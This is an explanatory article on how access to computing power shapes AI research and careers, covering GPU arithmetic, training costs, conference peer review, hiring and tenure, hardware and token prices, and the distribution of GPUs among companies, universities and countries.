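# Access to computing power and careers in AI research

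## How AI research is done, published and rewarded

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) is largely experimental. Researchers train a computer model or take an existing one, test how it behaves and write up the results. Most of these experiments run on specialised chips that are expensive to buy and operate. Large technology companies have far more of these chips than universities do, and rich universities have more than poor ones. People in the field get doctoral places and jobs largely on the strength of their papers, so a shortage of chips may also hold back a career. Any such effect would be indirect, because several steps lie between lacking chips and missing out on a job, and some of them involve no computing.

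### Compute

*Compute* is the field's word for computing power, either the amount a project uses or the amount its researchers can get. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images on screens, but the chips do a very large number of simple calculations at the same time, and the arithmetic inside AI models consists of such calculations. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that the standard measure of a chip's speed is floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. Modern chips are so fast that researchers usually count in trillions of FLOP/s (TFLOP/s).

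Researchers describe the size of an experiment by multiplying the number of GPUs by the time they run. One GPU running for a day is a GPU-day, so four GPUs running for 18 days make 72 GPU-days, or 1,728 GPU-hours. The amount of computing in a GPU-hour varies, partly because newer GPUs are faster than older ones. In addition, no chip works at its peak speed for a whole experiment, since it spends part of the time waiting for data or for other chips. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a language model of the same name, reports about 66 TFLOP/s from each GPU in the main stage of training, or 21% of the chip's peak. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), an attempt to build good behaviour into a model from the start of its training, newer chips sustained 382 to 415 TFLOP/s, about 40% of their peak. An hour on one of the newer chips therefore did roughly six times as much arithmetic, although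 both projects count it as one GPU-hour.

### What different kinds of work need

*Pre-training* means training a model from scratch on a large body of general data, such as text from the web. It needs more compute than any other kind of AI work. A model consists of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and processes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. As a rule of thumb, passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens therefore takes roughly $6ND$ operations.

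*Excess Separability* (2026), which sets out a method for detecting whether a model has already seen a test's questions, applies the rule to a model with 410 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens of text. The result is about $5\times10^{17}$ operations, or about five hours on a consumer GPU that manages 30 TFLOP/s in practice. The rule is also close for larger runs. For the smaller model in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, it predicts about 740 GPU-hours at the speed the chips sustained, and the run took 790.

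Pre-training runs vary enormously in size. The smallest of the four models in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) took about 48 GPU-hours, which a student with a single GPU could manage in a weekend. EngGPT2 took about 235,000 GPU-hours. The 70-billion-parameter model in *Apertus* (2025), which a team trained at the Swiss national supercomputing centre, took around 6 million. The leading companies' projects are larger still, and Epoch AI estimates that they need tens to hundreds of thousands of chips.

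*Fine-tuning* trains an already trained model further for a particular task, on much less data. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, fine-tuning took between one and ten GPU-hours per model, compared with 48 to 390 for pre-training. Authors often group fine-tuning with other late adjustments as *post-training*. For EngGPT2, post-training took about 4,000 GPU-hours, which is under 2% of the total but still six weeks of work for four GPUs. Researchers outside the big companies can do such work because some developers release *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download and adapt.

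Running a model, called *inference*, does not change its parameters, so it skips the more computationally demanding part of training. A single answer takes seconds, but a study may need many thousands. Researchers can run an open-weight model on their own GPUs, or they can pay a company by the token to use a model on the company's machines, in which case they need no GPUs of their own.

To analyse a model, researchers run it, record the numbers that pass through it and look for patterns in them. This can take very little computing power. *Excess Separability* estimates that passing 4,000 test questions through a model with 1.4 billion parameters and recording its internal state takes under a minute on a consumer GPU. Larger models need more and better hardware. *Latent Introspection* (2026) tested whether open-weight models of 32 to 72 billion parameters can detect a concept that researchers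 have planted in their internal workings. It involved no training. The main experiments took about 75 GPU-hours, but the whole project took about 600 because roughly four-fifths of the compute went into preliminary and discarded runs.

These kinds of work overlap. An analysis may require specially trained models, and training them then takes most of the computing time, as in *Excess Separability* (an estimated 60 to 80 of about 100 GPU-hours). A theorist who proves something about learning algorithms may need no GPU.

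### How papers get published

In most sciences researchers publish in journals, but in AI they publish mainly at conferences. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR cover machine learning in general, ACL covers language and CVPR covers images. The field also has journals, which review papers whenever they arrive, and NeurIPS (2026) gave 88 papers from three journals a place at its December meeting. Most authors nevertheless work towards fixed conference deadlines. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* set a deadline of 6 May for full papers and gave 24 September as the date for decisions. ICLR's call for papers for 2027 set its deadline for the next day, 25 September, with decisions due on 16 December. Authors whose papers are rejected by one conference commonly revise them and submit them to the next.

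After the deadline, the organisers send each paper to several reviewers, who are also researchers, and to an area chair, a more experienced researcher who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. Review is double-blind, meaning that reviewers and authors do not see each other's names. NeurIPS (2026), in its *Main Track Handbook*, asks reviewers to rate a paper's quality, clarity, significance and originality and to give an overall score from 1 to 6. The two middle scores are for borderline papers, and the descriptions of both give "limited evaluation", meaning too few experiments to support the claims, as an example of a reason to reject. An author short of compute could well lose points for this. NeurIPS also reminds area chairs in the handbook that not all papers "require extensive computational experiments", and it lets authors label a paper as theory so that reviewers judge it accordingly.

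Authors then answer the reviews, often with new experiments. ICLR allowed two weeks for this in November 2026. A group with four GPUs can run at most 56 GPU-days of experiments in two weeks, so if a reviewer asks for one that needs 72 GPU-days, the group cannot finish it in time.

The main track of NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers in 2025, or 24.52%, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Reviewers judge papers without knowing much about the authors' resources. Some conferences have begun to collect this information, but CVPR, which made a form on compute compulsory in 2026, kept the answers from reviewers, and NeurIPS does not use its own compute reports in reviewing. Many authors state in the paper how much compute they used, but reviewers rarely learn how much the authors had available.

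Many authors also post a *preprint*, a public version with their names on it, before or during review. Both NeurIPS and ICLR allow this, and NeurIPS tells reviewers not to look for preprints. A reviewer who has already come across one may know who wrote the paper, so review is not always anonymous.

The first author on an AI paper, typically a student, did most of the work. The last is usually the senior author, who leads the research group and supplies money, advice and often hardware. Hiring committees look mainly at first-author papers when judging young researchers and at last-author papers when judging established ones. Both conferences fix the list of authors at submission, so a colleague who later lends GPUs to help meet a reviewer's request cannot be added as an author.

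### The career ladder

A research career usually begins when an undergraduate or master's student joins a professor's project. The student then applies for a PhD, a research degree that takes roughly three to six years depending on the country. Admissions committees read grades, a statement of interests and letters of recommendation from researchers who have supervised the applicant. Many applicants in AI already have a paper, so competition over publications starts before the PhD.

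PhD students try to build a record of first-author papers, and many spend a few months as research interns at a company. Companies choose interns based on their papers and interviews, and a referral from an employee can decide whether anyone reads the application. Interns can use the company's GPUs during the internship, and may leave with new co-authors and a recommendation letter from someone well known.

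After the PhD, some people take company jobs. Others take temporary university research jobs, called postdocs, or apply directly for faculty positions. Company recruiters again look at papers, referrals and interviews and, for some jobs, experience with large training runs. Universities ask for a publication list, a research plan and letters from senior people in the field, and invite a few candidates to give a talk.

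A new assistant professor then has a fixed period, often about six years in the United States, to earn *tenure*, a permanent post. Grants now matter as well as papers. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, describe assistant professors who must set up a research programme, publish, mentor students and teach while continually writing funding proposals. In their experience, universities often treat winning grants as a sign of excellent research. Both are long-standing professors describing promotion from their own perspective, and they want others to check their account with surveys and interviews.

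Published papers count at every career stage, partly because the people who decide who advances cannot judge all the work themselves. *Submission policies for ICLR 2027* lists helping institutions allocate "jobs, tenure, grant money, compute, etc." as one purpose of peer review. Papers therefore help researchers get compute, as well as compute helping them publish.

### From the cost of an experiment to a job

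A shortage of compute can affect a career directly, when a researcher lacks the hardware that a career step requires, or indirectly, when the step requires no hardware but the shortage has left the researcher with a weaker record.

| Step | What a shortage of compute could do | How |
|---|---|---|
| Designing an experiment | The team cannot run it, or runs it on a smaller model | Directly |
| Choosing a topic | The researcher avoids questions that need large runs | Directly |
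| Peer review | The authors cannot run the extra experiment that a reviewer wants | Directly |
| Publication record | The researcher has fewer papers, or publishes them at less selective venues | Indirectly, through the steps above |
| Letters, referrals and internships | Senior researchers have less work to praise | Indirectly |
| Hiring | The candidate looks weaker on paper | Indirectly, except where the job calls for experience with large runs |
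| Tenure and promotion | The professor's own group produces less and wins fewer grants | Both |

Access to compute can affect tenure both directly and through publications, because a professor needs compute again to run a laboratory. Hiring committees do not assess a candidate's access to compute. If it affects hiring, it does so mostly through what the candidate has managed to publish.

The steps also form a loop. A good job brings hardware, students and a better chance at the next grant, and these lead to more papers. Sociologists call this *cumulative advantage*. Allen and Taufer describe a version among universities, in which more staff and infrastructure help professors win grants that then pay for more staff and infrastructure. They say this can happen, but not how common it is. Conference rules can add slightly to the advantage. Under ICLR's 2027 author guidelines, people who have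 never published at a major venue, and whose co-authors have not either, may submit only one paper. One acceptance, or one published co-author willing to review, lifts that limit.

An effect tends to shrink as it passes through many steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better hardware raises a student's expected number of accepted papers from 3 to 3.6, and that each further paper adds five percentage points to the chance of a particular job. The hardware then raises the student's chance of getting that job by three points. That is a modest gain in a single application and hard to detect among the other influences on a hiring decision, though a feedback loop could enlarge it over a career. This is one reason researchers know much more about the early steps than the late ones. Another is that prices and papers are public, while recommendation letters and hiring files are confidential.

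The largest difficulty in measuring how compute affects careers is that access to it tends to come with other advantages. A student of a famous professor at a rich university may have more GPUs, better advice, stronger classmates and a more influential recommendation letter. A comparison of students with many GPUs and students with few would show a gap in job offers even if the GPUs had contributed nothing. To isolate the effect of compute, researchers need cases where access to it changed while the rest stayed roughly the same, such as a programme that gave free computing time to some applicants and narrowly turned down others much like them.

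## What an AI experiment costs

The cost of a training run depends on how much arithmetic it needs, how fast the chips work and what a day on a chip costs. Two lines connect these quantities:

$$\text{GPU-days per run} = \frac{\text{operations in the run}}{\text{chip speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times 86{,}400}$$

$$\text{cost of project} = \text{GPU-days per run} \times \text{price per GPU-day} \times \text{number of runs}$$

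Utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that the run reaches, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Researchers can look up the chip's speed and estimate the number of operations from the size of the model and its data. They usually have to measure the utilisation, and they can only guess the number of runs.

Training Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023, takes about 1.9 × 10²¹ operations. The A100, a data-centre GPU common in universities, has a peak speed of 310 TFLOP/s. At that speed, the run would take 71 GPU-days. At 40% of peak speed, roughly what *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* achieved, it would take 177 GPU-days, and at EngGPT2's 21%, about 340.

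A paper needs more than one run. To show that a new training method helps, researchers have to train one model with it and another without it (the baseline). Training also starts from random numbers, so the same recipe gives a slightly different model each time, and careful researchers train each version perhaps three times, which makes six runs. They must also search for good settings, such as how far to adjust the parameters at each step, and some runs crash or turn out to contain a bug. *Latent Introspection* used eight times as much compute in total as in its main experiments. If the same ratio held for training, a six-run study of Pythia-1B would need about 3,400 GPU-days even at full chip speed, which is more than two years on four GPUs.

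### What academics have to work with

Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues at Brown University surveyed academics about their hardware and then measured how long models take to train on it (*$100K or 100 Days*, 2024). They circulated the questionnaire for three weeks in April 2024 by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic chat groups. Fifty researchers at 35 institutions answered, about 60% of them PhD students.

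The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Renting added little, because 85% had no budget for cloud computing, meaning GPUs rented over the internet. About 66% rated their access to GPUs at 3 out of 5 or lower. A score of 3 meant "I can run many but not all experiments that I wish to", so this group includes people with fairly mild complaints.

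Respondents also faced limits other than the number of chips. One reported waiting up to two or three days for GPUs to become free, and another said waits were much longer around deadlines. 41% said their cluster could not spread one job over several machines, which in practice limits a run to one machine's GPUs, usually eight at most. Only 17% pre-trained models, all with under a billion parameters, while 70–80% used GPUs for tasks such as fine-tuning, running models and training small ones.

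The survey is more than two years old and has a small sample of fifty volunteers, and people annoyed about GPUs may have been more likely to answer. It is still useful because it describes how long a researcher can keep the GPUs, which a count of chips leaves out.

### How long a run takes

For the second part of the study, Khandelwal and colleagues timed the training of nine language and image models, with between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, on four types of GPU. They used one, two, four or eight GPUs in a single machine. After a warm-up, they timed a few training steps on random data and multiplied up to estimate how long the full original run would take. The tests covered nearly 3,000 configurations and took about 2,000 GPU-hours, or 83 GPU-days.

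They began with the arithmetic above, assuming 100% utilisation. Then they timed the Pythia models using ordinary software on its default settings, and the runs took about six times as long on average as calculated. The calculation counts mainly the large matrix multiplications and leaves out the time spent updating the parameters and waiting for data to arrive from memory. The gap varied a lot. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia on one A100, the formula gives about 31 days and the default settings took 232. For Pythia-1B on four A100s, it gives 18 days and the default settings took 41. In 9 of 20 combinations of Pythia model and GPU type, the default settings could not train the model at all.

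The team then looked for faster settings that left the training recipe unchanged. Some changes cost the user nothing, such as converting the model's code into a form tuned for the GPU, or swapping in faster hand-written versions of its main operations. Others save memory at the price of speed:

- *Checkpointing* throws away intermediate results and recalculates them when needed.
- *Sharding* splits the model's data between GPUs so that each holds less.
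- *Offloading* moves some of that data to the computer's ordinary memory.

The memory-saving methods slowed training on a single GPU, but with several GPUs they often sped it up, because a chip with free memory can process more examples at once. The best mix of methods depends on the model and the GPU, so the team tried up to 22 combinations for each setup. The best was on average 2.3 times as fast as the middling one and 4.7 times as fast as the worst. A student who picks a combination without testing can expect to wait about twice as long as necessary, and a test takes only a few hours.

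With the best settings, the Pythia models trained 4.3 times as fast on average as with the defaults. Training Pythia-1B on four A100s took 18 days instead of 41, or 72 GPU-days instead of 164. EleutherAI had originally used 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. Most of the reduction from 192 to 72 comes from the settings and needs no new hardware.

The estimate of 72 GPU-days is probably optimistic. The formula gives 71 for a chip that never waits, so 72 implies a utilisation of about 98%, far above that of the real training runs described earlier. The true utilisation may be somewhat lower, because the count of operations is approximate, but the benchmark also leaves out delays that affect real runs. Its data were ready in advance, and it timed only a few steps, which include none of the interruptions of a run that lasts weeks. Khandelwal and colleagues warn that actual runs may carry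 extra overhead. Comparisons between machines are safer than the number of days, because the same method produced the figure for each machine.

### Six runs or thirty

Hao and colleagues put the median length of an AI research project at 123 days. The table shows how many complete runs of Pythia-1B fit into that time. The timings and the September 2024 prices come from Khandelwal and colleagues. The price of the eight-card RTX 3090 machine is the total price of its parts.

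| Machine | Price | Days per run | Complete runs in 123 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 RTX 3090s (gaming cards) | $4,000 | 109 | 1 |
| 8 RTX 3090s | $21,000 | 30 | 4 |
| 2 H100s | $60,000 | 16 | 7 |
| 4 A100s | $85,000 | 18 | 6 |
| 4 H100s | $130,000 | 8 | 15 |
| 8 H100s | $250,000 | 4 | 30 |

A group with four A100s can run one method and one baseline three times each before the project ends. That leaves no runs for finding good settings or recovering from a bug, so the group has to choose the right idea before seeing any results. The group with eight H100s can make the same comparison and have 24 runs left for working out what to compare.

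The slower group also loses more time to each mistake. Researchers usually design the next run after looking at the last one. Someone who notices a wrong setting at the end of an 18-day run has lost a seventh of the project, while the same mistake on the faster machine takes four days. If each idea had a 10% chance of working and one run were enough to tell, six runs would give a 47% chance of at least one success, and thirty would give 96%. The 10% is invented, and real ideas are not independent draws, since people learn from failures. But learning from failures also takes runs, so it should help the faster group more.

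Thirty runs is an upper limit, because no group has working code on the first day or keeps its machine busy every night. Groups with little hardware can also try ideas on a smaller model first. The 160-million-parameter Pythia takes three days to train on four A100s, so 41 runs fit into the project, and the group can save the billion-parameter model for the end. But a method that works on the small model may fail on the large one, and the group would find out with no time left. If the A100s reached only 40% of their peak speed, a run of the billion-parameter model would take about 44 days, and the group would finish only two runs.

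### Buying and renting

In 2024, buying a machine was much cheaper than renting one for anyone who kept it busy. A machine with eight A100s cost under $200,000, while reserving an equivalent one from Amazon's cloud service for five years cost about $650,000. Spread over every hour of those five years, that is about $0.57 per GPU-hour to buy and $1.85 to rent. The purchase price leaves out electricity, cooling and staff. Universities often pay for these centrally, so a professor choosing between buying and renting may not see those costs. On the same five-year basis, Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that one run of Pythia-1B cost about $800 on A100s and $600 on H100s. The H100 was therefore cheaper per run despite its higher purchase price, provided that the buyer could find the money up front.

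Prices for top chips have not come down since. In April 2026, *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs* (Goldman, 2026) put the price of Nvidia's AI chips at over $30,000 each, about what an H100 cost in September 2024. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research at Nvidia, told Goldman that "we're all supply constrained" and that his own teams wanted more GPUs than they could get.

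GPU rental prices have both fallen and risen. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a price index that combines prices from many cloud providers with surveys. By this index, the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, rented for $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 and about $2.80 from the middle of 2025 to March 2026. The index does not reflect a shortage that SemiAnalysis reported from February to April 2026, when H100s without a long commitment were listed as sold out. Typical contract prices rose from $1.45–1.95 in October 2025 to $2.10–2.70 in April. SemiAnalysis, which helps AI companies find GPUs, also described the difficulty of renting a cluster in *The Great GPU Shortage*.

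Later in the year, the price of the H100 on Ornn, a platform for trading computing power, rose 22% in a month to $3.28 an hour in early September, according to 정 (2026) in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. Chips normally get cheaper as they age, but companies that could not get newer ones were falling back on the H100. By mid-October the price in actual deals with specialist cloud firms was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A summary by gmays, *AI Compute Scarcity Emerges as GPU Rental Prices Surge 48%*, reports a larger jump over two months, from $2.75 to $4.08 an hour, but for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, so it is weak evidence about prices for the older hardware that most academics use. The shortage may have been easing by December, when brokers told The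 Information, for *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, that some start-ups had committed to more servers than they needed.

The price of renting a GPU depends more on the provider than on the date. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) lists H100s from $1.38 an hour on small marketplaces to $12.29 at the largest cloud companies, with Google's list price at about $11.06. One run of Pythia-1B, which takes 32 GPU-days on H100s by the benchmark, would cost about $2,100 at October's transaction price, $2,700 at the median advertised price and $8,500 at Google's list price. Six runs at the transaction price would cost about $12,600, or about $100,000 with the eightfold overhead of *Latent Introspection*.

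At $2.74 an hour, $30,000 rents one H100 continuously for about 15 months. Buying therefore makes sense for a group that expects to use its GPUs most of the time for several years. A group that needs eight H100s only for the last two weeks before a deadline is better off renting, which costs about $7,400, than buying the machine for $250,000. But renting requires a cloud budget, which 85% of the survey's respondents did not have, and GPUs available to rent at that time.

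### Paying by the token

When researchers use a company's model instead of their own GPUs, the cost depends on the number of input and output tokens. Companies quote prices per million tokens, and Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* tracks a daily average across providers.

Simple question-and-answer tests cost little. Asking five models 4,000 questions, three times each, with 2,000 tokens per answer, uses 120 million tokens, which would cost $600 at an illustrative price of $5 per million.

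Research agents use many tokens because the model usually rereads everything that has happened so far at each step. An agent is a program in which a model works through a long task by itself, for example by writing code, running it and using the output to decide what to do next. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, the history holds 200,000 tokens by the hundredth step, but the model has processed 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 10 million. Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the total. A study that gives an agent 500 such tasks, three times each, needs about 15 billion tokens, which cost $15,000 at $1 per million. Companies usually charge less for text the model has already read, which can make the bill much smaller, but the strongest models cost more than $1 per million tokens.

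Falling token prices do not necessarily make AI experiments cheaper. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price of paid tokens fell 39% between October and November 2026, but customers used 79% more of them, and total spending rose 8%. Those figures cover the whole market, where most buyers are not researchers, but spending can rise in a research field too, because cheaper tokens let authors afford longer tasks and more repeats, which readers may come to expect.

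Token spending is also harder to fit into a university budget than hardware. A GPU bought for one student can be reused by the next, but tokens can only be used once. Token prices can also change during a project. *Universities push for AI firms to be more transparent on costs* (Times Higher Education, 2026) covers a sector-wide statement in October that asked AI companies to be clearer about costs.

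University-wide deals help only partly. LAist's *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (2026) reported in November that the University of California is buying ChatGPT access for all its students and faculty for $1.2 million, despite faculty objections. Such a subscription lets people type questions into a chat window, but most experiments need a program to send a model thousands of questions, and that access is billed separately.

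A US federal grant can pay directly for something only if the university can assign the cost to the funded project with reasonable accuracy. Metered tokens for one experiment should qualify, because the bill shows who used them and when. A monthly subscription that the same person also uses for teaching and email is harder to justify, and the university may have to repay the money if an auditor rejects the charge. Universities can also set stricter rules. An online post in October 2026 described one that refused to let grants pay for AI tokens, but a single post doesn't show how common this is.

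Overhead can further favor buying equipment over paying for services. US universities have generally charged it on services such as cloud computing but not on large equipment. At a 50% overhead rate, $10,000 of tokens takes $15,000 out of a grant, the same as a $15,000 machine.

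## Which institutions and researchers have GPUs

Buying GPUs takes money up front, and companies have much more of it than universities. A few universities also have much more than the rest. Inside a university, GPUs often belong to one professor or institute, so the university's total doesn't reliably show how many a particular student can use.

### Companies and universities

Large owners use many kinds of chip, so analysts convert their holdings to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI, in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), divides each chip's peak speed by that of an H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the peak speed of an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit doesn't account for the time that chips spend waiting.

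Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at about 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a total that has grown 3.3-fold each year since 2022. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about 5 million H100-equivalents, almost 4 million of them from chips it designed itself, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

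These figures overstate what company researchers can use, because the owners rent out much of their hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute, while Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, cannot use a large part of Google's. Epoch AI found in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that the developers of the strongest models probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. They use part of that to answer customers, and Epoch AI's estimates do not separate this from research.

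Only a rough comparison is available for individual researchers. Klyman, Bao and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* that academics with access to compute typically have one to eight GPUs, while industry researchers may have thousands. The typical respondent to Khandelwal and colleagues' survey had four, which is within the academic range. The figure of thousands applies to the best-supplied company researchers, and even Nvidia's teams have complained of shortages.

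By late September 2026, SpaceX had 550,000 GPUs in operation at a single site, Colossus 2, according to State of AI Report's *Compute Index* (2026), which bases this figure on a post by Elon Musk. Harvard's main AI cluster, one of the largest at any university, has 1,144.

The gap is also growing. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions*, looked at more than 50 leading institutions and estimated that computing capacity grows by about 18% a year at universities, 43% at national laboratories and 78% in industry. At those rates, the ratio of industry capacity to university capacity grows almost eightfold in five years. The survey covers scientific computing in general. The gap in AI chips is probably widening faster, since the world total has more than tripled each year and companies own most of it.

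### Rich and poor universities

In 2023 and 2024, Harvard announced the purchase of 384 H100s, the University of Texas at Austin 600 and Princeton 300. Klyman and colleagues counted all three among the world's best-equipped universities because of these purchases. *UT Eclipses 5000 GPUs to Increase Dominance in Open Source AI* (2025) announced that UT Austin had since passed 5,000 GPUs, including more than 1,000 for its Center for Generative AI, which reserves them for the university's own researchers. Students there compete with outsiders for many of the other GPUs, because the university's supercomputing centre also serves scientists across the country. Shu and colleagues reported in 2025 that Texas A&M was spending $45 million on a machine with 760 GPUs of the H100's generation.

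Much less is known about lower-ranked universities. Shu and colleagues concentrated on roughly the top 50 and left out small clusters, generally those with fewer than 100 GPUs. The clusters they included still varied widely, with Purdue's newest machine listed at about 25 times the peak speed of Clemson's cluster.

Research budgets are better documented, and they limit what a department can buy. Using the Computing Research Association's annual Taulbee survey of computing departments, Allen and Taufer report that median research spending in PhD-granting departments rose by about 50% between 2020 and 2025. US consumer prices rose by about a quarter in the same period, so the real increase was nearer 20%.

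In the most recent year, spending grew mainly at the departments that already spent the most. It rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million at the 90th percentile but barely changed at the 10th and 25th percentiles. The sample has only 57 departments, so the 90th percentile depends on the fifth or sixth largest spender, and one or two big awards could change it substantially. It would take several more years of data to establish a trend.

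Allen and Taufer also compared 146 US universities in the top category for research activity, known as R1, by whether their states are in EPSCoR. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of computing research at universities, runs this programme for states that have won little federal research money. In the 2024 financial year, the median R1 university in EPSCoR states spent $6.1 million on computing research, compared with $14.9 million in other states. An eight-H100 machine at $250,000 would cost about 4% of the smaller budget and under 2% of the larger one. Both budgets must also cover salaries, which usually take priority.

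These figures measure money for all computing research, including work that needs no GPUs, so they are only indirect evidence about hardware. They also leave out most of the institutions likely to have the least hardware, because the Taulbee survey covers only departments with PhD programmes. Allen and Taufer found little systematic data on regional universities and colleges that mainly teach undergraduates.

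Grants to close the gap have become harder to win. The NSF's total funding held steady in the 2025 financial year, but it made about 20% fewer new grants, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%. Shared national computers help, though researchers at R1 universities used roughly three-quarters of the computing time on them between 2014 and 2023.

### Harvard's cluster

Harvard's GPUs are concentrated in the Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence. Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, funded it with a $500 million gift. According to a Yale report cited in the Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026), $150 million of the gift is for computing over 15 years, including engineers' salaries. That is $10 million a year, more than the median R1 university in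 an EPSCoR state spends on all its computing research.

The institute gives its affiliates priority through a system of tiers. Other Harvard schools sign agreements to use the cluster, and the medical school runs a separate cluster for sensitive patient data. The standard rules limit each user to 16 GPUs at a time and each account, which several people may share, to 96. Twelve accounts at their limit would need 1,152 GPUs, slightly more than the cluster has.

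These limits are still generous by academic standards. In the previous section's benchmark, eight H100s train Pythia-1B in four days, so a student with 16 could finish in about two days if the work splits well between machines. A group with four A100s needs 18 days.

In October 2026 Harvard was considering spending about $25 million on a second cluster of roughly the same size. Bernardo Sabatini, who co-directs the institute, said this one would be "a University resource for all". He called demand for GPUs at Harvard "essentially infinite" and estimated that the purchase would double the university's AI capacity. He and a second person familiar with the talks said the sum was not final.

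Harvard's $25 million may not buy 1,100 GPUs. At $30,000 a chip, it would buy about 830, without any servers or networking, and Texas A&M's machine cost about $59,000 per GPU. Harvard could reach 1,100 by choosing cheaper chips or negotiating a discount.

### How researchers share GPUs on campus

A professor can buy a machine with a grant or with the start-up money that universities give new faculty. Only the professor's group uses it, and the students can usually agree among themselves who runs what. The professor can also buy servers and put them in the university's cluster, where technicians maintain them. Shu and colleagues call this a "condominium" arrangement. Typically the owner's group has priority and others may use the servers when they are idle, but the system can stop other people's jobs when the owner wants the servers back.

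Everyone else relies on the shared part of the cluster. Users submit jobs to a program called a scheduler, which starts each job when enough GPUs are free. The university sets rules for the order of jobs, based on factors such as who paid for the hardware, how much the user has run recently and how long the job has waited. A job that needs eight GPUs in one machine often waits longer than a job that needs one, because all eight have to be free at the same time.

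Queues lengthen sharply when a cluster is nearly full. In the simplest mathematical model, with one machine and jobs that arrive at random, the average wait is

$$\text{wait} = \text{average job length} \times \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the fraction of time the machine is busy. If jobs last a day and the machine is busy 80% of the time, the average wait is four days. At 95% it is 19 days. A rise of less than a fifth in demand therefore makes the wait nearly five times as long. A cluster with many machines has shorter waits, but they climb in the same way as it fills up. Many groups want extra runs in the weeks before a conference deadline, which would explain the longer waits that a respondent to Khandelwal and colleagues' survey reported.

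Many clusters also limit how long a job may run. A PhD student at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, said in an undated forum thread started by the user South-Conference-395 that the institute had about 500 GPUs, mostly A100s. Another commenter said that jobs there could run for at most seven days. Under that limit, an 18-day run would have to save its progress and rejoin the queue twice. A third commenter described a university with 208 H100s, shared by every department and some outside institutions. Students there get some free hours each month and must apply for more. These accounts are anonymous, but such rules are common on shared clusters.

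### A student whose supervisor owns no GPUs

These rules decide which experiments a student can run if their supervisor owns no hardware. Suppose a university gives each student 1,000 free GPU-hours a month on H100s (a generous, invented figure). That is about 42 GPU-days, and one run of Pythia-1B takes 32. The student can finish one run a month, or about four during a typical project. A student whose supervisor owns eight H100s could finish 30 over the same project. If unused hours expire, the first student also cannot save them up for a deadline.

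The student can still fine-tune small models or analyse existing ones. Anything larger usually requires applying for an allocation, which takes time and often needs the supervisor's signature, or finding a co-author who has GPUs. The student may have to work on the co-author's question to use those GPUs.

University announcements give the number of GPUs, but new students rarely know how many they can use at once, for how long, or who goes first when the cluster is full. Applicants would learn more by asking a supervisor's current students.

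### Countries

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate where AI chips end up. This works because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that encloses a chip and connects it to its memory. Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

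China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the compute, so its average chip is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere. US export controls officially keep out the fastest chips, but Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

These shares include company data centres such as Colossus 2, which an American student has no right to use, so they are a poor guide to the GPUs academics can use. The machines that governments and universities run for science matter more to researchers outside companies. The table gives, for several countries, the largest such machine with H100-generation chips that State of AI Report lists as running.

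| Country | Machine | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | JUPITER | 23,536 |
| Switzerland | Alps | 10,752 |
| Japan | ABCI 3.0 | 6,128 |
| United Kingdom | Isambard-AI | 5,448 |
| Spain | MareNostrum 5 | 4,480 |
| Saudi Arabia | Shaheen III | 2,800 |
| Taiwan | Nano4 | 1,760 |
| Singapore | ASPIRE 2B | 1,536 |
| Sweden | Arrhenius | 1,528 |
| France | Jean Zay | 1,456 |

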